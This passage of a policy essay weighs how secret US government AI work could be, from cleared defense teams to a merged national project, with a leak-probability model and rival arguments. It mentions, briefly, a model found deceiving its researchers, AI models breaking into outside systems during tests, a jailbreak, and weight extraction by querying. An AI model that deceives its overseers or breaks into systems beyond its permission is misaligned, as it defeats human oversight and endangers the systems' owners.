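**Cleared teams** suit the military because an agency can keep its use of AI secret while the model stays on public sale. It might hide the data it gives the model, the targets it chooses or the flaws the model finds in a foreign network. The team doesn't need a lead over its rivals, since China can't reproduce an American war plan by training a better model. It can also be small and consist of US citizens. Shareholders will accept classified work they know little about, as they do at Lockheed Martin.

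If a cleared team discovered something useful for training models in general, and the government had paid for the work, the government could classify the result. The company might then be unable to use it in its own products, so companies with good commercial prospects would be reluctant to let their best researchers work under such terms. A proven theft of model weights could change their minds, especially if the government offered to pay for the security. The cleared team might then grow to include everyone who trains the newest models. This seems the most likely route to much greater secrecy, because the government would not have to seize a company and each step could look like an ordinary contract.

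**A merged national project** would need nearly every condition at once. The 2026 scares did not come close to producing one. A reported jailbreak led to an 18-day ban, and weaknesses found in widely used cryptography led to public warnings. The government would probably also need authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it, even during the Korean War. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before agencies take sweeping control of AI, under a doctrine that reserves major economic and political questions for Congress. If the companies agreed to merge, as they do in *AI 2027*, the government could avoid a legal dispute over its authority.

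Money would be a problem even then. If a merged project stopped selling its best models, taxpayers would have to cover several companies' computing bills, and Anthropic's alone is tens of billions of dollars a year. If it kept selling them, attackers might be able to extract sensitive information, including the weights, by querying them. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this when a model is connected to the internet. Researchers have already recovered parts of one OpenAI model by querying it.

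Getting rivals to hold back is even harder. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek give away models that are typically about half a year behind the best American ones, which limits how long an American capability can stay exclusive. An American project can't order them to stop, but the Chinese government could, perhaps to keep a dangerous capability for itself. American secrets might then last longer, but both countries would be hiding their best work, and each would know less about the other's progress.

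The need for a frightening event also conflicts with the need for a long lead. By the time a model frightens Washington, several companies may be only months away from building one like it. If the government locked up the leading model, others could catch up before the staff had finished moving. The timing would work better if the first alarming systems were very expensive to build, or if AI that does research had begun to pull one lab well ahead.

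### How many people can keep a secret?

Both scenarios put a few hundred people in the inner circle, and a simple formula shows why the number matters. Suppose that N people know a secret, that each has the same small chance p of leaking it in any year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)

The expected number of leaks is N × p × t, and the chance of no leaks is exp(−N × p × t).

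To put a number on p, imagine a lab where 5,000 people leak something serious about once a year between them. Then p is 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A silo of 300 people would expect 0.06 leaks a year, and its chance of at least one would be 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 6%. The same value of p gives these results for other groups:

| People who know | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
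| 50 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A silo could therefore probably keep a secret for the year or so that matters most in *AI 2027*, but a project that lasted a decade would have a nearly even chance of leaking.

The rate of one leak a year is only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist Grimes tried to estimate p from real cases to find out whether a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could have stayed secret. He used three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance, which he took to involve up to 30,000 people for six years; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years); and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). He assumed that each secret had at least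 a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

Grimes's estimates of p run from about 0.000004 to 0.000245 a year, so 0.0002 is near the pessimistic end. For a silo of 300 people, his estimates give a yearly chance of exposure between 0.1% and 7%. Using his lowest estimate, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of failure. With p at 0.0002, the limit falls to about 50 people.

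His formula replaces the N × p above with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. For 300 people this hardly changes the answer, but for 5,000 it lowers the chance of a leak in the first year from 63% to 47%.

Grimes acknowledged that his data were rough. The 30,000 people were the NSA's whole staff, most of whom knew nothing about the program, so the real p for those who knew was probably much higher. On the other hand, he could study only secrets that had come out, so his sample would leave out a group that had a lower p and kept its secret for fifty years.

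*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) explicitly assumes that people leak independently. That assumption is doubtful for an AI project, because an alarming event affects everyone at once. Suppose that p, each person's chance of leaking in a year, is 0.0001 in nine years out of ten but rises to 0.0011 in the tenth, when researchers find signs that a model is deceiving them. The average is still 0.0002, but the silo's chance of a leak is 3% in a quiet year and 28% in the frightening one. Secrecy would be most likely to fail when a project's leaders most wanted it to hold, as happens when the whistleblower reveals Agent-4.

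People also differ in what they know and why they might talk. A clearance process can screen out careless or indebted people, which lowers p, but it can't easily identify an honest person who will one day be horrified by the project. Espionage isn't random either, because a foreign service chooses its targets and can use a list of 300 names to decide whom to approach.

Also, not every leak exposes the secret. The Manhattan Project recorded more than 1,500 leaks in roughly three years, from a workforce that peaked at about 129,000. That is at least 0.004 leaks per person per year, some twenty times the rate assumed for the lab, yet Germany never learned what the project was doing. Most of the leaks were fragments that revealed little by themselves. Klaus Fuchs did more damage than hundreds of careless workers because he understood the whole design of the plutonium bomb. Most people in a small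 silo would understand their project well enough to do similar damage.

If AI models did most of a secret project's research, the project would need fewer researchers, so fewer people would have to know about it. But the models would themselves be a security risk. Anthropic's models have already broken into outside systems during tests.

### The case for a national project, and the replies

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a secured national project. It was published by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government. Harris and Harris spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data-center builders. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They also argued that Beijing may at times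 know more than Washington about what the labs have built, because US agencies are not free to spy on American companies. In their view, the US has no lead to lose until the labs are secured.

They think a government project would need a new data center with security built in from the start, since many important components come from China and could contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. The project would also disrupt similar work by adversaries. Planning has to start before an emergency because secure buildings and chips take years to produce. Many of the fixes they propose would be worth making even if the government never launched the project.

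Much of this rests on anonymous sources. Insiders interviewed for an earlier investigation said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but no such theft has become public. The same kind of source was right about the pace of automation. In February 2025, lab employees said that AI wrote as much as half of their company's code and that the share would reach 75% by the end of the year. By September 2026, it was over 90% at Anthropic. However, employees can see how much code a model writes, but few are in a position to detect a foreign intelligence service.

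Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises in 2024 but denied that they lead to nationalization. He argued that electricity, steel and computing were all essential to military power, and none of them had a Manhattan Project. Governments usually leave the industrial base open and hide the last few steps. Anyone can study jet engines, but that is not enough to build a B-2 bomber. If AI is "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of different products, the military needs to protect only the data and tools it adds.

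This describes cleared teams well, and the Defense Department's agreements with eight companies resemble it. It fits less well if a model is dangerous without any secret additions. Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK with little human help and mainly needed computing time. Someone who stole such a model would already have most of the weapon. Tabarrok's argument therefore weakens as models learn to do more by themselves. But rivals soon match these models, which is a separate reason a national project is less useful.

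Rebecca Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison itself. A nuclear weapon does its harm when a president orders a launch, but she expects AI to do much of its harm after release, when large numbers of people misuse it. Guarding a secret laboratory would do little about models already in public use. She does find the comparison helpful for drawing attention to how much power one person can hold. American presidents can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

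Harris and Harris share her worry about concentrated power. They want controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, so copying that system would move the power from a chief executive to a president without dividing it. A national project would need a different control, such as requiring the consent of Congress or several officials, all of whom would have to know the secret.

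*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a race to build superintelligence. Anyone who believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage must also expect China to believe it. China would then have good reason to sabotage an American project, or even go to war, before the project succeeded. A race would also leave less time to make the system controllable and would give whoever controlled it enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer to hold back as long as each is confident that the other is holding back too.

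Harris and Harris reply, in effect, that the race has already begun. They cite Chinese plans to spend roughly $250 billion and say that Chinese labs would be serious contenders even without spying. If they are right, American restraint alone would achieve little. But secrecy makes a trust dilemma harder to escape, because neither country can check what the other is doing. A hidden American project would give China a reason to assume the worst, and China would see the data center by satellite anyway.

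Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, takes a position between the two sides. He is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but he thinks a few AI models are too dangerous for ordinary commercial security. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Medium-risk models would have to pass through safety evaluations, and the state would protect their weights and most sensitive methods. High-risk models and the methods for building them would become state secrets, handled by people with clearances. He thinks this might make a full Manhattan-style project unnecessary. His plan would need a new classification system that could survive the free-speech objections, and someone would have to decide which models were high-risk before a company finished training them.

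By the fall of 2026 some people wanted the government to take over the AI companies for reasons that had little to do with spies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" should not control it. Ackerman complains that most people can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether researchers who predict catastrophe are building something lethal or promoting their employers' shares. Nationalization would address that complaint only if it let the public see more of the work, and the project that Harris and Harris describe would let the public see less.
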